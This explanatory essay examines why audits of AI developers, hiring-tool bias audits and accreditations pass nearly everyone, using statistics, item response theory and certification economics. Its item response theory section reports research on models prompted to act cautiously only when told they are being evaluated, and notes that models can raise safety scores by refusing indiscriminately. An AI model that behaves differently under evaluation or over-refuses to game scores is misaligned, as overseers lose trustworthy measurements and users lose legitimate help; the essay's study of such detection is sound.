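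Readers can't judge how strict an audit is from its pass rate alone, because a high pass rate can also come from an industry in which few developers are deficient. In this example the strict audit does have a lower pass rate, 82.4 per cent, than the lax one. But suppose that only 2 per cent of developers are deficient, and that a very strict audit passes 5 per cent of those and 98 per cent of sound developers. Its pass rate is 96.1 per cent, almost the same as the lax audit's, but the chance that a developer that passes is deficient is only about 0.1 per cent.

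| | Lax audit | Strict audit | Very strict audit, safer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient before the audit | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Sound developers that pass | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Deficient developers that pass | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Pass rate | 96.4% | 82.4% | 96.1% |
| Deficient after a pass | 18.7% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Deficient after a failure | 56% | 91% | 49% |
| Entropy of the verdict (bits) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
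| Share of the uncertainty about deficiency that the verdict removes | 2% | 57% | 65% |

The lax audit and the very strict one have nearly the same pass rate and nearly the same entropy. The last row compares the entropy of "sound or deficient" before the verdict with its average entropy afterwards. By that measure, the lax audit resolves almost none of the uncertainty, while the very strict audit resolves about two thirds.

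The row on failures shows that a failure under a very strict scheme can be misleading. In the safer industry, about half of the developers that fail are sound, because there are so many sound developers that a 2 per cent error rate fails about as many of them as there are deficient developers that fail. A regulator would have to recheck a failed developer before punishing it.

Could a regulator work backwards from the pass rate to the share of sound developers? *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the formula that epidemiologists use for this. In the notation above, it is

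share of sound developers = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

In the lax audit this gives (0.964 − 0.90) / (0.98 − 0.90), or 80 per cent, which is correct. But dividing by only 0.08 magnifies any error in the observed pass rate. If that rate were 97.4 per cent instead of 96.4, the estimate would rise to 92.5 per cent. In the very strict audit the denominator is 0.93, and the same error would move the estimate by about one point. When f equals s, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate, because an audit that passes sound and deficient developers equally often provides no evidence for telling them apart.

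A regulator must know f, the rate of false passes among deficient developers, to use any of these formulas. The schemes described earlier do not report it. The rate could be high for several reasons, including weak evidence rules and auditors who want to keep their clients.

### Item response theory

In practice, developers differ by degrees, though we have so far treated each one as either sound or deficient. A criterion that is trivial for one developer may be difficult for another. Exam designers handle this with item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on a single scale. In an audit, the developers correspond to the test-takers and the criteria to the questions.

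Each developer has a level θ, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In the two-parameter version of the theory, the chance that a developer meets a criterion is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A developer whose level equals the difficulty of the criterion has a 50 per cent chance of meeting it. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance rises around that point. Suppose Alder's level is 1, Birch's is 0, and a is 1. On a criterion of difficulty 0, Alder has a 73 per cent chance and Birch a 50 per cent chance. On an easier criterion, of difficulty −3, their chances are 98 and 95 per cent. Their levels still differ by 1, but they would get the same result on the easier criterion about 94 per cent of the time.

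Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much an auditor learns about a developer's level from one criterion. With a = 1, a criterion set at the developer's own level gives 0.25. A criterion three units easier gives 0.045, so an auditor would need five or six of them to learn as much as from one at the developer's level. The floor effect is the same size, since a criterion three units too hard also gives 0.045.

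Information adds up across criteria if their results are independent once the developer's level is fixed. The standard error of the estimated level is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 25 well-placed criteria, it is 0.4. With 25 criteria that are each three units too easy, it is 0.94, nearly as large as the gap between Alder and Birch. A long checklist of easy criteria can therefore look thorough but fail to distinguish the two.

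*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that doubling a criterion's discrimination, a, quadruples the information it gives when its difficulty matches the developer's level. But a more discriminating criterion also loses information faster as developers improve beyond its difficulty. With a = 2, a criterion's information is 1.0 at that match but only 0.01 when the developer is three units above it, less than a quarter of what a criterion with a = 1 gives there.

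### What researchers found when they applied it to AI models

Researchers have applied the theory to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for testing models, by treating each model as a test-taker. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of questions from the results of 102 language models. They then tested other models, always choosing the question that would give the most information at the model's estimated level. On a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, this gave more valid and less erratic results than randomly chosen questions did, with one fiftieth of the questions. Many of the questions with low discrimination turned out to have wrong answers in the answer key. Similarly, an audit criterion may fail to separate developers because its wording is ambiguous and auditors apply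 it inconsistently, rather than because it is too easy.

The closest parallel to a saturated audit comes from safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six of them. On one benchmark of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95 per cent of the time, yet the fitted safety levels of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This seems to suggest that a better statistical method can make a saturated audit informative.

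The large number of prompts made it possible to tell high-scoring models apart. A model with a score of 0.957 fails 43 of 1,000 prompts, and one with a score of 0.999 fails 1, so even the raw counts differ clearly. On every benchmark, fitted levels put the models in almost the same order as raw scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. An audit with 30 criteria can't separate developers this finely. A developer with a 95.7 per cent chance of passing each criterion would pass all 30 about 27 per cent of the time, and its result would then be the same as that of a developer with a 99.9 per cent chance on each who also passed all 30.

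*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that harder questions did not always separate models better. Questions in college mathematics and abstract algebra were relatively difficult but among the worst on average at separating models, while those in high school government and politics were among the best. Simply making a criterion harder might turn a test that everyone passes into one that developers fail more or less at random.

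Questions also differ in what they measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found no single underlying level of safety. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation in the models' levels, and three factors explained 77 per cent: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and behaviour where harm depends on the context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model could raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately.

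Developers probably have several separate levels too. In the index by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI met 80 per cent of the criteria on disclosing safeguards in its model and DeepSeek met 20 per cent, but OpenAI met none of the criteria on computing power and DeepSeek met 44 per cent. The two-parameter model cannot represent this reversal. It assumes that a test-taker with a higher level has a better chance on every question, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains. If an auditor forced all the criteria onto one scale, the ranking of OpenAI and DeepSeek would depend largely on how many criteria of each kind the checklist contained.

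Item response theory also raises a question of fairness, because it can assign different levels to two models with the same number of correct answers if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination. *Position* (2025) warns that this may mislead readers. If Alder and Birch each met 28 of 30 criteria and an auditor ranked Alder higher, Birch would reasonably ask why its two failures counted for more. A scheme would need to publish the weights before the audit.

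One technique that does transfer well is to look for improbable patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy questions and passing hard ones, because this needs only a rough idea of which criteria are easy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, but only on some of the questions. The check flagged at least 80 per cent of these runs, but also 10 per cent of ordinary models. It missed most runs in which a model was cautious throughout. An auditor could use the same reasoning to recheck the findings when a developer withstands a professional attempt to steal its model weights but cannot produce a list of the staff with access to them.

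### The problem of small numbers

The numbers themselves do not transfer to AI audits, because there are far too few developers. An audit of six developers on 30 criteria produces 180 results. From these, the two-parameter model would need to estimate a difficulty and a discrimination for each criterion and a level for each developer, which is 66 quantities in total. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, only nine of the results would be failures.

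Estimates of a question's discrimination can be unreliable even with many more test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38 per cent on another. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent. Each half could contain up to 96 models, 16 times the number of companies that signed the accord.

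When every developer meets a criterion, the results show that it is easy but not how easy, since any sufficiently low difficulty fits them equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions with no variation in results before fitting their model. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that difficulty and discrimination describe a question only in relation to the models tested, so an auditor could not borrow values from a different group of developers.

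Even the pass rate is uncertain. If the auditors of all six signatories report a pass, that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 39 per cent. At that rate, the chance of six passes in a row would be 0.61⁶, or about 5 per cent. The upper limit after n passes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also allows other levels of confidence.

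The six passes leave uncertain how often an audit like this one would fail developers like these, which matters to anyone relying on the next round. With 13 developers and no failures, the upper limit on that failure rate is still 21 per cent. Bringing it down to 5 per cent would take 59 passes in a row, or almost ten years of annual audits of six companies. Those 59 results would not be independent, because the same auditor would often be examining the same company with much the same staff.

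Six passes don't show which kind of audit produced them. All six developers would pass the lax audit about 80 per cent of the time and the very strict audit of a safer industry about 79 per cent of the time. All six would pass the strict audit of the riskier industry about 31 per cent of the time, so six passes wouldn't rule that out either.

Some cruder measures need only a few scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. Their index, exp(−R²), where R is the ratio of the two gaps, approaches 1 when the top five are indistinguishable. By this index, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. They use "saturation" only for scores close to the highest achievable, and "stagnation" when the leaders are indistinguishable for other reasons, such as a noisy test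 or a shared weakness.

Auditors could calculate this index from a scheme's published scores, but the result depends heavily on how much independent evidence the criteria are assumed to provide. Suppose the best of five developers meets 95 of 100 criteria and the fifth meets 90. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This gives an index of 0.83, which they would class as high saturation. If all 100 criteria count as independent evidence, the index is 0.16, which they would class as low. The index is more useful for ranking a scheme's sections from most to least saturated than for declaring any one of them saturated.

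### What auditors can do with six developers

Before the audit starts, experts can estimate how hard each criterion is to meet. Several people who know the industry could separately judge how many of ten sound developers would meet it, and how many of ten deficient ones. If they expect all ten sound developers and nine deficient ones to meet it, the criterion will add little information. If they expect nine sound developers and three deficient ones to meet it, the criterion is worth including.

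The auditor can then combine these judgements with the results. Suppose the experts expect 20 per cent of developers to fail, and are about as confident as if they had seen 20 earlier audits with four failures. After six further passes, the combined estimate is four failures in 26 audits, or 15 per cent. This estimate still depends mostly on the experts' judgement. They may be wrong, and if they work for the developers or the auditors, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

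Repeating the audit with a second team helps if the audit is reasonably good. In the strict audit, where deficient developers have a 20 per cent chance of passing, only 4 per cent would pass two independent audits, and a developer that passed both would have a 1 per cent chance of being deficient. In the lax audit, two passes would lower that chance only to 17.4 per cent. The benefit also shrinks if the teams make the same mistakes, for instance because both read the same misleading policy and neither looks at the systems.

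When nearly everyone passes, two auditors can agree often by chance. If each passed 95 per cent of developers at random, they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. The two scorers in the study by Wan and colleagues agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, which is a much better result because far fewer items passed. The average initial score was about 31 per cent, and random scorers with that pass rate would have agreed only about 57 per cent of the time.

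Planting faults is the most direct way to measure false passes, because whoever plants a fault knows the right answer. The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its own staff this way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory slips mock cases into the routine work of sections such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The laboratory first studied how evidence normally arrives in each section, so that the mock cases would look real. The programme runs alongside the annual proficiency tests required for the laboratory's accreditation.

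In most proficiency tests, analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* reports concerns that these tests are too easy and that analysts may behave differently during them, both of which could inflate accuracy. The same concerns would probably apply to an AI auditor who knew which file contained the planted fault.

The owner of an AI audit scheme could plant faults with the help of one or two executives at a developer. They could leave a former employee's account active on a system holding dummy model weights, for example, or remove the sign-off from the record of one safety test. The auditor would know that faults might have been planted, but not where. If the auditor found all of 20 planted faults, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 14 per cent of such faults. Planting three or four faults at each of six developers would be enough to reach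 20, so the test is possible even in a small industry.

A deficient developer may have many faults, and the auditor needs to find only enough of them to fail it, so the rate of false passes may differ from the rate of missed faults. But if the auditor passed deficient developers at that same 14 per cent rate, a pass would lower the chance of deficiency from 20 per cent to 3.4 per cent. This holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. An abandoned account shows up in an access log, but a safety test that measures the wrong thing may leave no trace in the records.

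## Why do nearly all audited organisations end up passing?

At least seven causes can push a pass rate towards 100 per cent, and several may operate at once. Readers can often tell them apart using information other than the verdicts, such as how many companies never applied or the scores just below the pass mark.

### Practice improves

The most welcome explanation is that audits prompt organisations to improve. A developer that has to show an auditor a list of everyone who can copy its model weights may check that list for the first time and delete dozens of old accounts. If its competitors do the same, they will all deserve their passes.

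Real improvement should also show up in places the auditor didn't examine. Suppose the share of developers that meet a criterion on protecting weights rises from 50 to 95 per cent in three years. If security has improved, specialists hired to steal the weights should succeed less often, and developers should do better on related questions that nobody announced in advance. The criterion and its evidence rule must also have stayed the same, because loosening either would raise the pass rate by itself. If the specialists succeed as often as before, something other than better security probably explains the higher pass rate.

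Improvement also takes time, so the pass rate should start low and climb. If 95 per cent of companies pass in a scheme's first year, they may have prepared well, or the criteria may have required nothing new.

### Companies help to write the criteria

Many of the people who know how to run an AI developer safely work for one, so whoever writes the audit criteria needs their help. But these employees, such as the company engineers in California's SB 813 working groups, have a reason to resist any requirement that their employers would fail.

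Suppose six developers test each new model before release, for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 weeks respectively. They vote on a minimum testing period, and each supports only a minimum that it already meets. If the decision must be unanimous, the minimum will be one week, and all six will pass immediately. If four votes are enough, the minimum will be three weeks, and two developers will have to test for longer or fail.

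Companies can also narrow what an audit covers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments on the law's rules, which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the software it covers. Lobbying also helped limit the audits to sex and race, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age, so a tool that screens out older applicants can still get a clean audit.

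A reader can check whether negotiation over the criteria explains the high pass rate by comparing the drafts of a standard with the final text, and the final text with what companies were already doing. Negotiation is a likely explanation if criteria that several companies would have failed were removed during drafting, and if most companies met the remaining ones before the standard existed.

### Likely failures stay out: New York's Local Law 144

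New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish very low ratios and still comply, though it would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it for discrimination.

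For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and employers largely judge for themselves whether a tool falls under the law. A tool is covered if recruiters rely on its score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance",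 meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

In the audits that employers posted, only nine of 386 impact ratios, or about 2 per cent, were below 0.8. (The paper elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96 per cent, which doesn't quite match.) But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why.

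An employer with a bad audit result may save money by not publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 of them receive at least one bad ratio. If 20 of the 40 employers with good results publish them, but only 3 of the 60 with bad results do, then 20 of the 23 published audits (87 per cent) will look good, compared with 40 per cent of all the audits.

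By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found a larger set of 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53 per cent of those audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier count, because the pass rate depends on whether one counts ratios or audits. The 386 ratios in the earlier count came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of the reports would still contain at least one such ratio.

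Missing records make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants from one group and half of the applicants from the most successful group, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their group and all belonged to the first one, its true ratio could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. On that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the true ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28 per cent.

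In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and concluded that the city had no effective system for enforcing it, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The regulator, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received very few complaints. One reason may be that the city's hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls, a figure reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

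The department had also checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. If each problem belonged to a different company, the pass rate was 97 per cent in the department's check and at most 47 per cent in the Comptroller's. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

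When companies likely to fail stay out, few companies take part and those that do get good results. The pass rate should fall if a regulator makes everyone take part. New York may soon test this. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department responsible for enforcement now has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff. If stricter enforcement makes reluctant employers publish their audits, the number of posted audits should rise and the average result should get worse. Voluntary schemes for AI developers could provide similar evidence by publishing how many companies applied, withdrew or failed.

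### Documents replace practice

An auditor who accepts documents as evidence may pass an organisation whose staff never follow them. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the policies, committees and job titles that outsiders expect, but keep their daily work separate from them, which is known as decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying. A developer's safety team may write a policy in good faith, and engineers hurrying to release a model may never open it.

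Decoupling is a particular risk with management standards, because they certify an organisation's procedures rather than its results. ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, requires a company to set environmental objectives and review its progress, but it doesn't limit how much the company may pollute. Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that some of their compliance was ceremonial, meaning that staff kept up the appearance of following the system without making it part of their daily work. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

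Some of New York's bias audits poorly reflect the practice they are supposed to describe. Of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16 per cent used test data instead of real applicants' records. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores will usually look fair however the real tool behaves.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data comes from its own applicants. The researchers found that four employers' reports on tools from the same vendor probably contained results from the same calculations. The rules allow pooling, so this may have been legitimate. But the employers may have set different cut-offs for rejecting applicants, and readers could not learn from the shared figures how any one employer treated its applicants.

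The clearest sign of decoupling is a mismatch between a developer's documents and what it does when tested. An auditor could read a developer's plan for shutting down a dangerous model, then ring the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. and ask for a drill. If all six developers have a plan but only two can carry it out, developers are passing for having a plan, whether or not they can carry it out. Another sign, over a longer period, would be that certified organisations have as many incidents as similar uncertified ones.

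### Shortfalls disappear before the verdict

Auditors often share their findings with a client before they write the verdict. The client can then correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend allowing as a matter of fairness, and repair real faults. A scheme may even help with the repairs before the final audit, as we saw with AIUC-1. A developer that closes its abandoned accounts at this stage becomes safer, and its pass is accurate.

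A pass is misleading if the auditor rewords a finding but the fault remains. An auditor's draft might state that Birch released two models without the safety review its framework requires. After meeting with the company, the auditor might change the final report to advise Birch to "strengthen its documentation of safety reviews". Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

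Draft audit reports would show what happened to shortfalls that don't appear in the final reports. Suppose auditors list 80 shortfalls in their drafts on ten developers and none in the final reports. A reader would want to know how many the developers fixed, how many were the auditors' mistakes, and how many the auditors reworded or dropped. An audit scheme could publish these totals without revealing any developer's secrets, but nobody can reconstruct the totals later if the scheme keeps only the final verdicts.

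Auditors can also learn from when the developer made its repairs. If old accounts disappear from the access list a week before each audit and build up again afterwards, the developer is cleaning up for the auditor and the benefit is temporary. Auditors need records from the whole year to see this pattern.

Even published audit results can disappear. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors were posting new audits at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the old ones. The researchers had to make their own archive to compare the two years.

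### Strong areas make up for weak ones

Many schemes add up points and compare the total with a cut-off, so an organisation can fail at something important and still pass by scoring well elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, Anthropic received a C+ overall despite a D+ for existential safety.

*Responsible AI Certification* (2022), an early draft of the Responsible AI Institute's certification scheme for AI systems, shows how audited organisations end up passing and how a scheme can limit this. Auditors would ask 89 questions, require supporting documents and score most answers from 0 to either 3 or 5. A system could earn a certificate with 50 per cent of the available points, silver with 60, gold with 70 and platinum with 80.

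The draft requires at least 50 per cent in each of its six areas, as well as a passing total. Without the minimum for each area, a system that scored 60 per cent in five equally weighted areas and nothing in the sixth would earn 50 per cent overall and pass. But a system can still pass an area despite failing part of it. The bias and fairness area covers the effects of bias, staff training on bias and testing for bias. If each part were worth ten points, a company could score full marks on the first two, do no testing and still earn 67 per cent for the area. With similar scores elsewhere, its system would qualify for silver.

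A long checklist makes this kind of pass more likely. Imagine a simpler scheme with 89 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight and one overall cut-off at 50 per cent. A developer with a 60 per cent chance of meeting each criterion would fall short on about 36 of them, but it would pass about 97 per cent of the time, because good and bad luck mostly even out over so many criteria. If the scheme instead required the developer to meet five particular criteria, it would pass only about 8 per cent of the time. (Both figures assume that the results are independent.)

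Section scores show whether organisations are passing on their totals despite failing individual sections. If most of the organisations that pass score near zero in at least one section, the cut-off allows high scores in one area of safety to make up for very low scores in another. The Responsible AI Institute planned to give each company a report with a score for every area and sub-area, but a buyer who saw only the silver mark would not know which points the company had missed.

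### Scores bunch just above the cut-off

A cut-off changes the behaviour of people near it. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research showing that measurements become less reliable as people use them for decisions, especially near the cut-off. For example, scientists have found creative ways to get their results past the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Researchers have found the same pattern in restaurant hygiene grades. In New York, inspectors add up points for violations, and a restaurant with 13 points or fewer earns an A. Far more restaurants score just inside that limit than just outside it.

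Such bunching has two possible explanations. Restaurant owners may do just enough cleaning to earn an A, in which case the grade is accurate but many kitchens barely deserve it. Or inspectors may overlook a small violation to spare an owner a B, in which case some of the A grades are false passes. Having a second inspector score the same restaurants without knowing the first score could help show which explanation is right. If the first inspectors were generous, scores would tend to worsen more on the second inspection for restaurants just inside the limit than for others.

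Bias auditors could achieve a similar effect by selecting the data or the version of a tool that gives the most flattering ratios, a risk Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking". The 2024 audits they examined used data from widely varying periods, which makes such selection possible but doesn't prove that it happened.

To test whether scores bunch just above the pass mark, an analyst compares the number just above it with the number just below. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100, and 30 organisations scored 70 to 72 while 10 scored 67 to 69. If scores were spread smoothly, the two groups would be about the same size, and chance would put 30 or more of the 40 in the upper group only about once in 1,000 tries. The test is much weaker with six developers. If three of them were near the pass mark and all three landed above it, that would happen by chance one time in eight. Auditors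 could still publish the exact scores, so that readers can see who only just passed.

### Why a certifier might prefer to pass everyone

All seven cases could arise even if everyone involved sincerely wanted an informative audit. But a certifier that wants to maximise its profit may prefer an uninformative one. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a sole certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014, a draft of a paper published in 2018) explains that all but the very worst sellers then pass.

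A simple example shows why. Sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows its own quality and can't change it. Buyers don't know it, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect on average. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly at no cost, and it announces its fee and rules in advance.

If the certifier passes everyone above a cut-off p and reveals nothing else, buyers expect a quality of (1 + p)/2 from a certified seller and p/2 from an uncertified one. The difference is 0.5 wherever the cut-off is, so the certifier can always charge just under 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, half of the sellers pay, and the certifier earns about 0.25 per seller in the market. With a cut-off of 0.01, 99 per cent pay, and it earns about 0.495. Lowering the cut-off brings in more customers without reducing what each one pays, so the certifier sets it close to zero.

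In the limit, every seller pays 0.5 for a certificate, and buyers expect a quality of 0.5 from every certified seller. Buyers would expect the same quality without a certifier, so they learn nothing from the certificate. A seller of quality 0.9 still pays because buyers would assume that a seller without a certificate was one of the worst. The certifier receives the whole value of the sale.

A certifier that revealed exact quality would earn at most 0.125 per seller in the market, a quarter of what it can earn by revealing almost nothing. To earn that much, it would charge a fee of 0.25. Only sellers with a quality above 0.5 would pay, because the rest would gain less than the fee from having their true quality known.

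The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. AI developers can already choose among several auditors, but they also pay those auditors, which could encourage leniency instead. The result also requires buyers to be suspicious of anyone without a certificate, which seems unlikely while most AI developers have never had an audit.

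Sellers in real markets can usually improve the quality of their goods. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, included this in their model and found that a certifier leads sellers to offer better goods because buyers can recognise quality more easily. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. The certifier's best policy in the model can take many forms, from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure.

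If an AI certifier behaved like the one in Lizzeri's model, nearly every developer would pay a high fee for its certificate, and independent tests would find as much variation among certified developers as in the whole industry.

### When a plain pass tells buyers more

A certifier may also reveal only passes for the public's benefit. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier makes no profit and wants to inform the public as well as it can. Sellers again know their quality, but applying now takes each of them a fixed amount of time and trouble, c, and they can choose not to apply. They show that publishing exact scores is never the most informative policy under these conditions, because it discourages mediocre sellers from applying.

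Suppose again that sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that applying costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 0.8 apply, so buyers expect a quality of 0.4 from everyone else. A seller of quality 0.6 would be left with 0.2 after the cost of applying, so it does better by staying out. If the certifier announces only who is above 0.5, buyers expect a quality of 0.75 from sellers that pass. The same seller would then be left with 0.35 after the cost, compared with 0.25 if it stayed uncertified, so it applies, and buyers learn that its quality is above 0.5.

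Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider "honors" grading, in which the certifier gives middling sellers a plain pass and the best sellers exact scores. The table shows the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality, so smaller numbers mean better-informed buyers. With no certification, the error is 0.0833.

| Cost of applying | Exact scores | Pass or fail, cut-off 0.5 | Plain pass plus exact scores for the best |
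|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| 0.25 | 0.0104 | 0.0208 | 0.0026 |
| 0.40 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |

Exact scores work better than a simple pass or fail when the cost of applying is low, but worse once it is above about 0.31. The mixed system does best in all three rows. With other distributions of quality and a high enough cost, a simple pass or fail can be the best system.

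In this example, a pass-or-fail certificate is most informative when the cut-off is 0.5, which leaves half of the sellers without one. Sellers who would fail do not apply, so every applicant passes. The certificate can therefore be informative even when all applicants pass, provided that readers can see who did not apply. The model does not justify a standard that everyone in an industry meets.

Environmental labels fit the prediction. Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined 174 voluntary labels and five mandatory ones. Only five of the voluntary labels gave exact or finely divided grades, while all the mandatory ones did. They caution that governments may be more inclined to make a label mandatory when the quality it covers is easy to measure.

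Their argument applies only partly to audits of AI developers. It treats quality as a single score, and they state that it does not suit tests that a single failure should be enough to fail, such as a check for hazardous chemicals. The theft of model weights could be such a failure. The argument also depends on sellers being free to stay out. Large developers covered by the Illinois law won't have that choice, so publishing detailed results there would not drive the weaker ones away.

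## Is a near-universal pass ever a good result?

A near-universal pass is a good result if the audit enforces a minimum standard, nearly everyone really meets it, and readers don't mistake the certificate for a sign of excellence. US hospitals offer a well-documented test of these conditions. Most are accredited, and accreditation is rarely refused. When government inspectors re-inspected a sample of accredited hospitals in 2019, they found serious deficiencies in about half.

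### The case for letting everyone pass

A minimum standard describes what every organisation owes the public, so a near-universal pass can be a good result. If every airliner is fit to fly, aviation inspectors should pass them all, and they don't need to ground a few to show that their checks are meaningful.

Much of an audit's benefit comes before the auditor arrives. Suppose two of six developers meet a criterion when a scheme announces it, and the other four change their practice in time for the audit. All six pass, so the results don't distinguish between them, but four developers have become safer. If those four keep up the practice only because someone will check, dropping the criterion because everyone meets it could undo the improvement.

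Hospitals can prepare for accreditation in much the same way. *Can hospital accreditation enhance patient experience?* describes a large teaching hospital in Hong Kong that first compared its practice with the accreditor's standards. It then worked on the gaps it found, from poor coordination across the hospital to faulty procedures in individual departments.

A scheme that must always fail someone would also be unfair to adequate developers. If an auditor failed the lowest scorer of six equally good developers every year, and their scores differed only by chance, each developer would have a 67 per cent chance of failing at least once in six years. Developers could not plan for such a standard, because the score they needed would depend on their competitors' scores. A developer that shared a useful safety technique with a competitor would raise its own chance of failing. Once no important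 differences between developers remained, the auditor would have to fail one of them over something trivial, such as the format of a risk report.

### The case against

The argument for a minimum standard assumes that readers know it is only a minimum, but many probably don't. Laura Wagner of the University of California, San Francisco, told the reporter Crist that some patients see accreditation as a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval", a reference to an American magazine's endorsement of consumer products. Some researchers also associate accreditation with excellence. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a South Korean study, contrasts licensing, which enforces minimum standards, with accreditation, which it links to the highest standards.

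The US government uses accreditation as evidence only that a hospital meets "baseline" standards. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses that term in its new rules for accreditors, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). Yet one member of the public who supported the rules wrote that they would help people feel confident that any accredited facility provides high-quality care.

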